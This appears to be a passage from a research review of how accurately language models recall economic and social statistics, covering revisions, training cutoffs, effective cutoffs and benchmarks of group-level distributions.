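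Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, provide evidence that repetition matters even without tables. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad to very narrow, and checked automatically whether the references were real. For 16 of the models they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters in the model and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how much the training text says about it. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants that the fit determines. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. A simpler straight-line fit put the gain from ten times as much literature at about 0.08. References are not statistics, and a topic with more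 papers also has more facts to learn, so the numbers may not carry over to official figures.

The logarithmic relationship may weaken one argument in *NaijaFacts*. Afolabi and colleagues infer that online prominence cannot cause the Nigerian deficit, because models score about the same on the United States and Britain even though the United States is far more present online. If statistics behaved like the references, doubling the text about a country would add only two or three percentage points, which a test with 100 questions could easily miss. A thousandfold difference would add about 24 points. Equal scores for Britain and the United States are therefore compatible with a large effect of repetition on Nigeria if Nigerian survey figures are hundreds or thousands of times rarer in training text, but nobody has counted them.

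The formula also conflicts with the statement in *NaijaFacts* that scale does not help. The three strongest models scored 28% or 29% on Nigeria in English, compared with 15% to 18% for the other three large models and 11% and 15% for the two small ones. More capable models recalled Nigerian statistics better, though still not as well as British and American ones.

Some Nigerian figures did appear in prose. When the final survey report came out, the newspaper Vanguard reported in *Nigeria’s total fertility rate drops to 4.8 per woman in five years* (2025) that the rate had fallen from 5.3 children per woman in 2018. One could therefore compare scores on the 81 survey questions by whether newspapers had printed the figure. But many people also repeat figures in the news, so separating the effect of appearing in prose from that of repetition would require counting how often each figure occurs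 in the training text, inside and outside tables. Nguyen and Lin did a simple version of this for neighbourhood names by searching Dolma, a public collection of training text. The same search would work for a fertility rate if it looked for the number and the country together.

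## Accuracy by date: old, revised and post-training figures

A model can recall an indicator accurately for one year and badly for another. In tests on US economic data, errors are largest for the mid-twentieth century, shrink towards the present, and grow again over the last year or so before the training cutoff. For dates after the cutoff, a model can only guess. Revisions are a separate problem because they leave several official values for the same month or quarter in the training text.

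### First prints and revisions

Economists call the first value an agency publishes for a period the first print, and any later change a revision. In July 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. In August it lowered the figure to 14,000, and in September it reported a loss of 13,000. All three figures are official. An answer of 147,000 matches the first print but is wrong by the September figure, according to which employment fell.

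Agencies revise figures when late data arrive, when they recalculate seasonal adjustments and when they change their methods. The employment figure for a single January can change a month after it first appears, and again by a large amount at the annual benchmark revision, according to *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026). GDP goes through a longer sequence of revisions. According to *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis issues an advance, a second and a third estimate for each quarter, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia archives these along with later vintages.

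Some indicators are revised far more often than others. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) reports an average of 12.9 revisions per US observation for payroll employment, 10.3 for real GDP and 1.9 for the unemployment rate. A question about GDP growth in one quarter can therefore have ten or more official answers. Revisions to consumer price inflation were negligible.

### The Federal Reserve study

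The most detailed test of recall by date comes from Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They tested the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without search, on four quarterly US series going back to the 1940s:

- the unemployment rate, averaged over the quarter
- inflation, measured as the change in the consumer price index over four quarters
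- growth in real GDP over one quarter, at an annual rate
- growth in industrial production over one quarter, at an annual rate

An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so a quarterly rise of 0.5% becomes about 2%.

Crane and colleagues told the model to reason step by step and give the fully revised figure as a single number, even if it was unsure. They ran each question ten times, used a second prompt to extract the number from each reply, and averaged the results.

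They had to repeat each question because the replies varied, even at temperature zero. At that setting, only 42% of pairs of replies to the same question began with the same 50 characters, compared with 22% at the default setting. The GDP figures varied almost equally at both settings, with an average standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. The published errors are for the mean of ten answers, so the expected error for a single answer is larger. If the standard deviation for the 2010s matches the average, a single answer about GDP growth in that decade would typically be off by about 1.3 points, compared with 1.07 for the mean.

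Crane and colleagues report the root mean square error:

RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ (answer − reference value)²]

Because it squares each miss before averaging, large misses count for more than they do in the mean absolute error. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.37 | 14.66 |
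| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 0.11 | 0.38 | 3.12 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

For the 2010s, the error in unemployment is less than 0.1 points, the precision to which the bureau publishes the rate. The error in GDP growth is much more serious, because growth averaged just over 2% in that decade. The model's GDP figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarterly swings. Since the 1980s, they have been about 0.3 points too high on average. Its figures for industrial production were too low on average in every decade before 2000 and too high afterwards.

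The larger errors for earlier decades in the table could have two causes. Models may recall those decades less well because less text from before the internet is available for training. But Crane and colleagues warn that the economy was also more volatile then. If a model's answers resemble an average over several quarters, they will miss by more when the true figures swing more, even if the model recalls every decade equally well.

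The table gives some support to this second explanation. If only age mattered, errors should fall from each decade to the next, but all four series have larger errors in the 1970s than in the 1960s. The 1970s were more turbulent, with two oil shocks and high inflation. Dividing each decade's error by the spread of the published figures in that decade would help separate the two explanations.

### Mixing first prints with revisions

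Crane and colleagues also asked for the first print of GDP growth instead of the revised figure. The error for the 2010s was then about half as large, 0.55 points instead of 1.07. The error was also smaller for first prints in the 1960s, 1970s and 2000s, but not in the 1980s or 1990s. Newspapers cover a first print widely and mostly ignore the revisions, so for recent quarters the first print probably appears much more often in the training text.

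The next question was whether the model keeps the two figures apart. Crane and colleagues took its answers for revised GDP growth from 1980 to 2019 and fitted a formula that predicts each answer from the two published figures for that quarter. If the model recalled only the revised figure, with some random error, the first print would receive a weight near zero. When they required the weights to add up to one, the best fit was

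answer ≈ 0.41 × first print + 0.59 × revised figure

Suppose an agency first reported growth of 2.0% for a quarter and later revised it to 3.0%. The formula gives 0.41 × 2.0 + 0.59 × 3.0, or about 2.6%. If no agency ever published 2.6% for that quarter, the answer is a numeric hallucination, although it is closer to the revised figure than the first reported figure is.

Asking for the first print shifted the weights toward it, to 0.66 for the first print and 0.34 for the revised figure, but the revised figure still influenced the answer. Crane and colleagues suggest that much of the training text discusses GDP without a clear date, so it doesn't show whether a number is a first print or a revision.

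The weights are averages, and at least two patterns other than blending could produce them. The model might give the exact first print in four runs out of ten and the exact revised figure in the other six. Or it might recall an intermediate vintage, since GDP is revised about ten times and a figure from partway through will often lie between the first and the last. Comparing each answer with every vintage in the Philadelphia archive would show which pattern is correct. In all three cases, a user who asks for the revised figure can't rely on getting it.

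### Mixing neighbouring quarters

The model's GDP figures are also smoother than the published ones, which could mean that its answer for one quarter draws on the quarters around it. To test this, Crane and colleagues asked for the first print and told the model not to use data from any later period. They then calculated two quantities for each quarter t:

ε(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

ω(t+1) = y(t+1) − F(t+1)

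Here y is the published first print, ŷ is the model's answer, and F(t+1) is the median forecast for the following quarter from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, made during quarter t. So ε is the model's error for quarter t, and ω is the part of the next quarter's growth that the forecasters did not predict. Nobody could have known ω during quarter t, so if it helps to predict ε, data from the next quarter have probably leaked into the model's answer for quarter t.

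The simple version of the test relates ε to ω alone. The fuller version also controls for growth in the current and previous two quarters and for the economists' forecast. The table shows how much ε changes when ω is one percentage point higher.

| Version | 1960–2024 | 1960–1989 | 1990–2024, without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −0.035 | −0.109 | −0.030 |
| Fuller | −0.015 | −0.268 | −0.164 |

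Only −0.268 and −0.164 are statistically significant. The second means that if next quarter's growth beats the forecast by one point, the model's figure for this quarter is about 0.16 points higher than it otherwise would be.

The simple version probably showed no effect because larger errors hid it. The model tends to understate growth in strong quarters and overstate it in weak ones, so its error depends mostly on growth in the current quarter. The simple version treats that variation as noise. The fuller version accounts for it and explains 82% of the variation in the errors for 1960–1989 and 65% for the later period, compared with almost none for the simple version. A smaller influence can then be seen.

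The two influences on ε may also partly cancel. The forecasters reply in the middle month of a quarter, before that quarter's GDP is published. An unexpectedly strong quarter can carry over into the next one, so ω tends to be high when current growth is high. High current growth raises ε, because the model understates that growth, while a high ω lowers ε.

Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. If the model arrived at its figures mainly by smoothing, they would expect the simple test to detect it too. The result also depends on the economists' forecasts being about as good as the information allowed, which Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) call a strong assumption in *Fake Date Tests*. A model that forecasts better than the economists could anticipate part of ω without seeing later data. Crane and colleagues reply that it would be odd for a model to out-forecast professionals but make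 recall errors that its own forecast could have corrected. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The fuller test also shows no effect for the whole period from 1960 to 2024, which includes the extreme quarters of 2020.

### Figures as they stood at the time

Historians and economists sometimes need to know which figures were available on a given day. Crane and colleagues tested this with 13 monthly US indicators. For every day in the 60 weeks from 1 January 2014, they told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. on that day and asked for the latest month for which the agency had published data. They asked each question ten times.

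Performance on any single indicator was good. For consumer prices, most answers named a month that the agency had not yet published on less than 7% of days, and the share was smaller for every other indicator. But the mistakes fell on different days for different indicators, so on 20.2% of days most answers were ahead of the true release for at least one of the 13. A model acting as an analyst in 2014 would therefore often treat unpublished data as available.

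The errors cluster around the release dates, as they would if the model recalled the usual schedule but not the exceptions. The unemployment rate usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, and the model dated its releases more accurately than those of the other indicators. But in January 2015, when the bureau published on the 9th, the model answered as if the report had come out on the 2nd.

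The opposite mistake, naming an old month after newer data had come out, was more common overall. In some replies the model described itself as conservative, so the team added an instruction to treat both mistakes as equally bad. Accuracy then improved for construction spending and fell for consumer prices, as the model mostly replaced answers that were out of date with answers naming months whose data had not yet come out.

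Telling a model to ignore later information does not work reliably either. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gave GPT-4o a false cutoff of December 2010 and asked it for the earliest estimate of US GDP growth in each quarter. When only the standing instructions mentioned the cutoff, the model answered for 50 of the 51 later quarters, with a mean absolute error of 0.05 points. When the question itself repeated the restriction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51, although it evidently still had the figures.

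Eliseev and Seleznev approached the same problem differently. They gave several models economic statistics, told them to use no other knowledge from after a certain date, and asked for an interest rate forecast. They then repeated the request with the same statistics and instruction but moved the supposed date of the forecast far into the future. A model that followed the instruction should produce the same forecasts both times, but none of the models passed this test.

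### A second study with smaller errors

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also measured ordinary recall, with no false cutoff, and found it much more accurate than the Federal Reserve study did. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, on monthly figures and quarterly GDP. For inflation, GDP, housing starts and payrolls, they asked for the earliest estimate and scored answers against the first published figure. The table gives mean absolute errors.

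| US indicator | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Housing starts | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| Monthly change in payrolls | 66.3% | 97.4% |

The bureau publishes the unemployment rate to a tenth of a point. If the model also answered in tenths, a mean error of 0.03 points means that roughly two thirds or more of its answers were exactly right. It recalled inflation and unemployment in the euro area, Britain, Japan and China about as well. The open model Llama 3.1 70B did somewhat worse on the US data. For dates before its training cutoff, its errors were 0.06 points for unemployment and 0.48 points for GDP growth.

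Part of the difference between the studies comes from how they measured errors. A root mean square error is never smaller than the mean absolute error for the same answers. If the errors follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about 80% of the root mean square error. Crane and colleagues found a root mean square error of 0.55 points for first-print GDP in the 2010s, which would correspond to a mean absolute error of about 0.44. That is still about three times the 0.15 in the table, which also covers the 1990s and 2000s.

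The definition of GDP growth might explain some of the rest. Lopez-Lira and colleagues in one place describe their measure as growth over a year, which changes more smoothly than growth over a quarter and is easier to get nearly right. But the published figures they scored against have a standard deviation of 4.48 points, which suggests quarterly growth at an annual rate, the measure the Federal Reserve team used. The remaining possible causes are the model and the prompt, both of which Crane and colleagues mention. GPT-4o had to give a number directly, while Claude had to reason in writing first and was told to estimate if unsure. The cause is still unknown because nobody has run both prompts on both models.

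GPT-4o's recall of payroll figures suggests that models do not always blur vintages together. Its average error over the whole period was 66%, partly because a percentage error becomes huge when the true change is close to zero. But over the 108 months from October 2014 to September 2023, the average error was 0.00%. Payroll figures go through more revisions than GDP, yet GPT-4o gave the first print almost without error in those months, so frequent revision alone does not make a figure hard to recall. A model can apparently keep a first print separate from later values if newspapers repeat it often enough.

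Housing starts provide evidence that a figure's age matters too. The average error was 1.1% for figures since October 2014 and about 5% for earlier ones, calculated from the published averages. Volatility could explain some of the difference, since the earlier period includes the housing collapse of 2007 to 2009, but it also includes the calmer 1990s.

### The year before the cutoff

Anthropic gives April 2024 as the cutoff for the Claude model in the Federal Reserve study. Crane and colleagues calculated the model's error over a moving window of six quarters. For most of the four series, the error roughly doubled in the year before the cutoff, though the samples are small. The last window includes the second quarter of 2024, for which agencies had published no quarterly figures by April, so the final part of the increase comes from forecasting rather than recall. But the error was already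 rising steadily before that window.

The proposed explanation is that text about a period takes time to accumulate. Press releases and news reports appear at once, but books and academic papers follow months or years later. When a developer collects training text in April 2024, sources have been repeating the unemployment rate for 2019 for more than four years, and the rate for February 2024 for only a few weeks.

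*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline with questions about news events. The team had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713. The questions concern events between 2021 and 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on a certain day. The team then used a statistical method to find the dates at which a model's scores drop. The same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had two drops, in September 2023 and March 2024. The first drop came about seven months before the model's stated cutoff, within the period in which its economic figures became less accurate.

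Grok 4 had no such gap, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B had longer ones:

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Dates at which scores dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have had its main training on text up to the first date and a smaller update later. The earlier dates call for caution, because Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and Mistral Medium 3 all have their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. These models come from four different developers, which are unlikely to have ended their main training data in the same week. The cause seems more likely to be something they share, such as a web archive, or a change in the difficulty of the questions.

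### Effective cutoffs

A stated cutoff usually gives the date of the newest text in the training data, but most of the text on a subject may be much older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well a model predicted the wording of each version. The month with the best predictions is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, and its effective cutoff for another source can be different.

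The RedPajama models show how large the difference can be. Their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the versions they predicted best were from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in it came from before 2023. They identified two causes:

- A new crawl of the web contains many old pages. Common Crawl's archive for 2023 includes copies of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016.
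- Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ slightly, for example in spacing or in the numbering of citations. Old versions have had more time to spread, so more of these copies survive.

A developer can counteract this by repeating the newest version in the training data. The Pile, an earlier training collection, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it have an effective cutoff of the same month.

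These models are now outdated, but the pattern persisted in later ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to five more recent open models. OLMo 2 7B, for example, has training data up to December 2023 but best predicts Wikipedia versions from September 2018. Across 13 older and newer models, this gap averaged 2.71 years.

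For social statistics, the risk is that a model will give the population or unemployment rate from an old version of an article. The experiments do not test this directly, because they measure how well a model predicts an article's wording, not how it answers questions about the article. A model might reproduce the older wording and still give the newest population figure if other sources repeated that figure often enough.

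A second experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues suggests how models could attach a recent date to old figures. They gave each model a sentence opening such as "In 2021 there" and compared the probabilities of a past-tense verb and a present or future one. They took the first year in which the past tense was less likely as the year that the model treats as the present. This estimate was within 0.85 years of the cutoff on average, much closer than the Wikipedia measure. OLMo 2 7B writes as if the year were 2024, but the Wikipedia text it matches best is more than five years older. If someone asks it for a country's current population, it could present a figure from 2018 as the current one.

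Stating today's date in the prompt does not solve the problem, because the date gives the model no new statistics. In the same study, adding the date changed the year that models named as the current one in 94.6% of tests, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%.

### After the cutoff

Crane and colleagues' model gave figures for dates up to 2027 when asked. The estimates continue smoothly from the last known values and miss later turns, such as the low GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025. The prompt required a number every time, so this does not show that the model would give such figures if it were allowed to decline. When Pęzik and colleagues allowed the same version of the model to answer that it did not know, it declined to answer 87% of the questions about events after March 2024.

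GPT-4o's errors for dates after its cutoff also look like values carried forward. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had to tell the model that its training data ran to the end of 2025 before it would give answers for this period. Its unemployment figures were on average 0.20 percentage points too low and its inflation figures 0.35 points too high. Unemployment had risen slightly since the cutoff and inflation had fallen, so both sets of figures were off in the direction of the last values in the training text.

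How much this matters depends on how fast the indicator changes. If a population grows at a rate g each year, a correct figure that is n years old is too low by

1 − 1 / (1 + g)ⁿ

If a population grows by 1% a year, an old figure for it is 1.0% too low after one year, 2.9% after three and 4.9% after five. A test that accepts answers within 10% of the reference value would still count the old figure as correct after ten years. If a recession raises unemployment from 4% to 6% within a year, the old unemployment rate is 33% too low. The population figure would take about 41 years to become equally wrong.

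Inflation can change even faster. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022 and 3.0% in the year to June 2023. In June 2023, a model one year out of date would have given about three times the true rate. The unemployment errors in the study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues stayed small after the training cutoff largely because the rate moved little between late 2023 and early 2025. The same model would have done far worse if its training had ended just before the pandemic, when US unemployment rose by more than ten points in two months.

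Old population figures are also easier to correct than old unemployment rates. If a country's population is growing, an old figure is too low, and a reader who knows its date and the growth rate can adjust it. An old unemployment rate may be too high or too low, and a reader can't tell which from its date alone.

More recent research has tested estimates made with current information rather than recall. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models web search and had them estimate 16 US indicators every hour before the official release. Over six months, GPT-5 tied with the median of Bloomberg's survey of economists on the study's overall score. Zhao and colleagues scored only estimates made before a release because they considered past values of these indicators likely to be in the models' training data.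 As a check, they let the models continue for five days after each release, and the estimates moved to the official figure. Search can therefore give a model figures published after its training cutoff, although it may return an old page. The experiment does not measure how well these models recall past figures without search, and the error sizes that Crane and colleagues found apply only to a model from June 2024.

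## Knowledge of how traits are distributed within a population

The US unemployment rate and Nigeria's fertility rate are headline figures, single numbers that describe a whole population. People often need a figure for a narrower group. A 45-year-old woman who is always tired might tell a chatbot her age, weight and smoking habits and ask how likely she is to have diabetes. The national rate is a poor answer because diabetes is more common among older and heavier people. She needs the base rate for people like her, which is how common diabetes is among them before anyone considers her symptoms.

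A conditional distribution gives the rate for every such group. Statisticians write it as P(Y | X), the probability of each value of Y among people who share the value X. Here Y is whether someone has diabetes, and X is a combination of age, sex and weight. The headline rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by the size of each group:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | X = x) × P(X = x)

A model that recalls only a trait's overall rate cannot use it to determine the rate in each group, because very different group rates can produce the same overall rate. For example, if half of a population is under 50, an overall rate of 10% could come from 10% in both halves, or from 2% among people under 50 and 18% among those 50 and over.

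The order of the two traits also matters. The share of burglary arrestees who are men differs from the share of men who are arrested for burglary. Suppose that a disease is three times as common among Black Americans as among everyone else (an invented ratio), and that they make up 13% of the population. Then the share of patients who are Black is (0.13 × 3) / (0.13 × 3 + 0.87), or 31%. Someone who knows only that the disease is "much more common in Black people" could easily guess a far higher share.

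### A benchmark of 169 distributions

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' knowledge of how traits are distributed within a population, using ten US datasets. The datasets include the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the FBI's arrest statistics, several health surveys, and surveys of drug use and household finances. Others cover political views, university degrees and occupations.

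Each task pairs an outcome with one or more traits. The 75 simpler tasks use a single trait, such as diabetes by age group, party affiliation by education, or the sex of people arrested by type of offence. The 94 harder tasks combine two to five traits and have a yes-or-no outcome, such as home ownership by age, education, sex and race. For the simpler tasks, the team counted how many people in the data gave each answer. Some groups in the harder tasks are small, so for these tasks the team fitted a statistical model to the survey and used its predictions as reference values. Many of these figures are unlikely to have been published, like the derived statistics of Renda and colleagues.

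The team asked the model for each distribution in two ways, one of which uses the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. For example, one prompt contains the question "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" and offers A for yes and B for no. If the model gives token A a probability of 0.01 and B 0.03, the software records 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%, as the model's estimate for 16-year-olds. Models can favour a particular letter, so the team repeated the question with the answers in different orders and averaged the results.

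The other way is to ask the model for the percentage directly. The model estimates the probability that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana by choosing one of 22 options: exactly 0%, twenty bands of five percentage points each, or exactly 100%. The software uses the midpoint of the chosen band as the model's answer.

Answer probabilities are a questionable measure of what a model would estimate. If 15% of 16-year-olds had used marijuana, "no" would still be the most likely answer for any one of them. A model that has learned to give the most likely answer should put nearly all its probability on "no", and the benchmark would record a rate close to zero. The same model might choose the correct band when asked for a percentage. Training chatbots to follow instructions could push the probabilities towards the most likely answer in this way, but it does not explain the low scores. When Plečko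 and colleagues compared models before and after such training on the harder tasks, the trained versions scored as well or better in every model family.

### How the scoring works

The score starts from the distance between the true distribution P and the model's distribution M:

D(M) = Σₓ P(x) × Σᵧ |P(y | x) − M(y | x)|

For each group x, this adds up the errors over all possible answers y. It then averages over the groups according to their size. The score compares this distance with that of a baseline, a simple rule that requires no knowledge of the groups:

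score = 100 × max(1 − D(M) / D(baseline), 0)

The uniform baseline gives every answer the same probability, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. The harder tasks also have a second baseline, which always answers "no" if at most half of the population has the trait and "yes" otherwise. The benchmark uses whichever of the two is closer to the truth.

Suppose that 10% of a group has some trait and the model estimates 25%. The model is 15 points too high on "yes" and 15 points too low on "no", so D(M) is 0.30. The distance for the uniform baseline is 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, which gives a score of 100 × (1 − 0.30/0.80) = 62.5. The distance for the "always no" baseline is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, which is smaller than the model's 0.30, so the score against that baseline is 0. The benchmark would use this score of 0.

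| Model's estimate when the truth is 10% | Score against uniform | Score against "always no" |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 95 | 80 |
| 25% | 62.5 | 0 |
| 0% | 75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The choice of baseline decides whether an estimate of 25% looks fairly good or worthless. The strict rule is defensible, since 25% is two and a half times the true rate and would badly mislead a patient. But it scores estimates of rare traits very harshly. If 1% of a group has the trait, the correct band is 0–5%, which the software treats as 2.5%. This is off by 1.5 points, whereas "always no" is off by one point, so choosing the correct band scores 0. Choosing exactly 0% ties with the baseline and also scores 0. A real task averages over many groups, most with higher rates, which softens this effect, but a low score on a rare trait is still weak evidence that a model doesn't know the rate.

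### The scores

The best average scores among the open models were low:

| Way of asking | One trait | Two to five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 22 | 17 |
| Stated percentage | 41 | 33 |

The scores roughly doubled when the question asked for a percentage, but they were still far from 100. How the question was asked explains only about a fifth to a quarter of the shortfall in the first row. Scores did not clearly decline as the number of traits rose from two to five, although each additional trait multiplies the number of groups. The team had expected a decline and suggests there were too few tasks at each level to detect it.

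Plečko and colleagues also calculated the score for answering with each outcome's overall average for every group. It was 46 points on the 63 harder tasks they used to compare commercial and open models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on these tasks, but every model would have scored close to 0 if the overall average had been the baseline. This is the paper's strongest evidence against the models, because people could use this baseline in practice. A reader who looked up the published overall rate for each outcome and ignored age, sex and income would have done about as well as, or better than, one who asked any of these models about each group.

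The models' estimates may still contain information about how the groups differ. Suppose a population is half young and half old, the true rates are 5% for the young and 25% for the old, and a model estimates 15% and 35%. It has the difference right but is 10 points too high for both groups. An estimate of 15% for everyone, the overall average, is also off by 10 points for both. The two answers get the same score, 33, although only the first contains information about age. Reporting the error in the overall level separately from the error in the differences would show which of the two the models get wrong.

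Models did best on the FBI arrest statistics, the American Community Survey, the sex of graduates by degree, and the sex and race of workers by occupation. For all of these except the American Community Survey, the agencies publish the exact tables on their websites, so the models may have recalled them. To test this, the team checked whether models scored higher on questions they answered with more certainty, and found no such relation. This is some evidence that the models had not memorized the exact questions. It is weaker evidence that they had not memorized the tables, since a model could have learned a percentage from an agency's website without having seen the benchmark's multiple-choice question.

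A training experiment tested whether models can learn these rates from descriptions of individual people. The team drew people at random from two of the surveys and had another model write a short story about each one, with facts such as age, education and drug use. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,500 stories per survey. For stated percentages, scores on the harder tasks did not improve, and scores on the simpler ones sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A sample of 2,500 people is enough to estimate an overall rate of 10% to within about a percentage point, so the stories contained information that the models failed to use. However, some of the drug-survey stories may contain false statements, because the printed prompt lists alcohol use twice, the second time with the value for cigarettes.

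Web search did not raise GPT-4.1's scores either. The team repeated 11 tasks on which the model had scored 0, this time with search switched on, and it scored 0 on all of them again. But scores cannot fall below 0, so an estimate could improve a great deal without changing the score. Eight of the 11 tasks are about marijuana, which roughly half of American adults have tried, so the 50% baseline is already close to the truth for many groups and hard to beat.

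Caution about sensitive subjects is not the main cause of the low scores. Of the 169 tasks, 118 mention sex or race, and most models did only slightly worse on these than on the rest.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Most are small open models, such as Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 27B, and the strongest, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from April 2025. The code is public, and GPT-4.1's gains over the open models suggest that current models would score higher. The 2025 scores cannot show whether current models would beat the overall average.

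### From missing distributions to causal claims

Plečko and colleagues draw a broader conclusion about cause and effect. It relies on a hierarchy that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed, with three kinds of question. Some are about what we observe, such as how common diabetes is among people who exercise. Others are about what would happen if we intervened, such as how many people would have diabetes if everyone exercised. The last kind is about what would have happened to a particular person in other circumstances. The argument runs:

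1. Language models do not have the correct observed distributions.
2. Without the correct observed distribution, causal assumptions alone cannot determine the answers to questions about interventions or alternative outcomes.
3. So nothing guarantees that a model's answers to those questions are correct.

An example shows why the second premise is plausible. Older people exercise less and have more diabetes, so comparing people who exercise with people who don't exaggerates the benefit of exercise. If age is the only complication, the rate that would result from making everyone exercise is

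P(diabetes | everyone exercises) = Σ P(diabetes | exercises, age) × P(age)

A model can use causal knowledge to determine that it has to adjust for age, but it cannot calculate the result without the conditional distribution that the formula requires.

The premise is a mathematical theorem, but how much an error in the distribution matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose the true diabetes rates are 2% with exercise and 4% without among the young, and 16% with exercise and 24% without among the old. If the two age groups are equally large, exercise lowers the overall rate by five points, from 14% to 9%. A model that puts all four rates five points too high still gets the correct effect, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A model that doubles all four rates gets an effect of ten points.

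The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a claim without a guarantee can still be true. Taken literally, the paper's version applies whenever a model's distribution differs at all from the true one, and every survey estimate differs from the truth a little. The size of the resulting error would be more useful to know, but the benchmark does not measure it.

Models can also learn about causes from medical journal reports of randomised trials, in which researchers assign a treatment by chance and measure its effect directly. A model that has read such a report can repeat the result without knowing how common the disease is in any group. The theorem does not apply here, since it concerns what follows from causal assumptions and observed data. The argument is most convincing when a model produces a new quantitative claim from memory that no trial has measured, such as how many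 cases a local exercise programme would prevent.

### Estimates of public opinion across countries

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* reports results that look more favourable. It tested four models between November 2025 and January 2026. A survey had asked roughly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and what share of people in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but the average guess was only 43%. The models had to estimate the average guess in each country. The table gives their mean absolute errors in percentage points.

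| Model | Given only the country's name | Also given data on the country, including the share actually willing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The extra data helped Claude and Llama but made the other two less accurate. Their estimates stayed too close to the actual share and did not allow enough for people's pessimism about each other. When the team supplied all its data and tested on held-out countries, Claude's error was 4.6 points, compared with 4.8 for a regression fitted to other countries' survey results. Matching the regression is a good result for Claude, since its prompt included no such results.

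The researchers think it unlikely that the models remembered the survey results, partly because swapping the names of rich and poor countries in the prompt hardly changed the errors. The models' training cutoffs support this view. The results came out in February 2024, after GPT-4o mini's stated cutoff of October 2023, yet when it was given only the country's name, its error was barely larger than those of Claude and Llama, whose cutoffs are later.

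The climate study's results differ from those of Plečko and colleagues partly because the two score errors differently. In a country where the average guess is 43%, the same as the world average, the uniform baseline misses by 7 points. On the benchmark from Plečko and colleagues, a model that misses by 7.6 points would score 0 because it does worse than that baseline, and one that misses by 5.4 would score 23. The climate study describes estimates with errors of this size as accurate, while the benchmark would count them as close to no knowledge. The climate study compares the models with regressions but not with a constant guess for every country, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' accuracy when given only a country's name reflects knowledge of that country.

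The two studies also test different things. The climate study covers only national averages, not regions or demographic groups. A model could estimate the average opinion in Peru well and still be unable to estimate how opinion there varies with age. Together, the results suggest that models can estimate broad averages reasonably well, especially when the prompt supplies a related figure, but are much less reliable about groups within the population.

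### Whether models exaggerate differences between groups

The benchmark's formula ignores whether each estimate is too high or too low, so its scores for arrests and occupations cannot show whether models exaggerate differences between men and women or between racial groups. Studies of medicine do measure the direction of errors. In most of them, researchers ask a model to invent patients and then count the patients in each demographic group.

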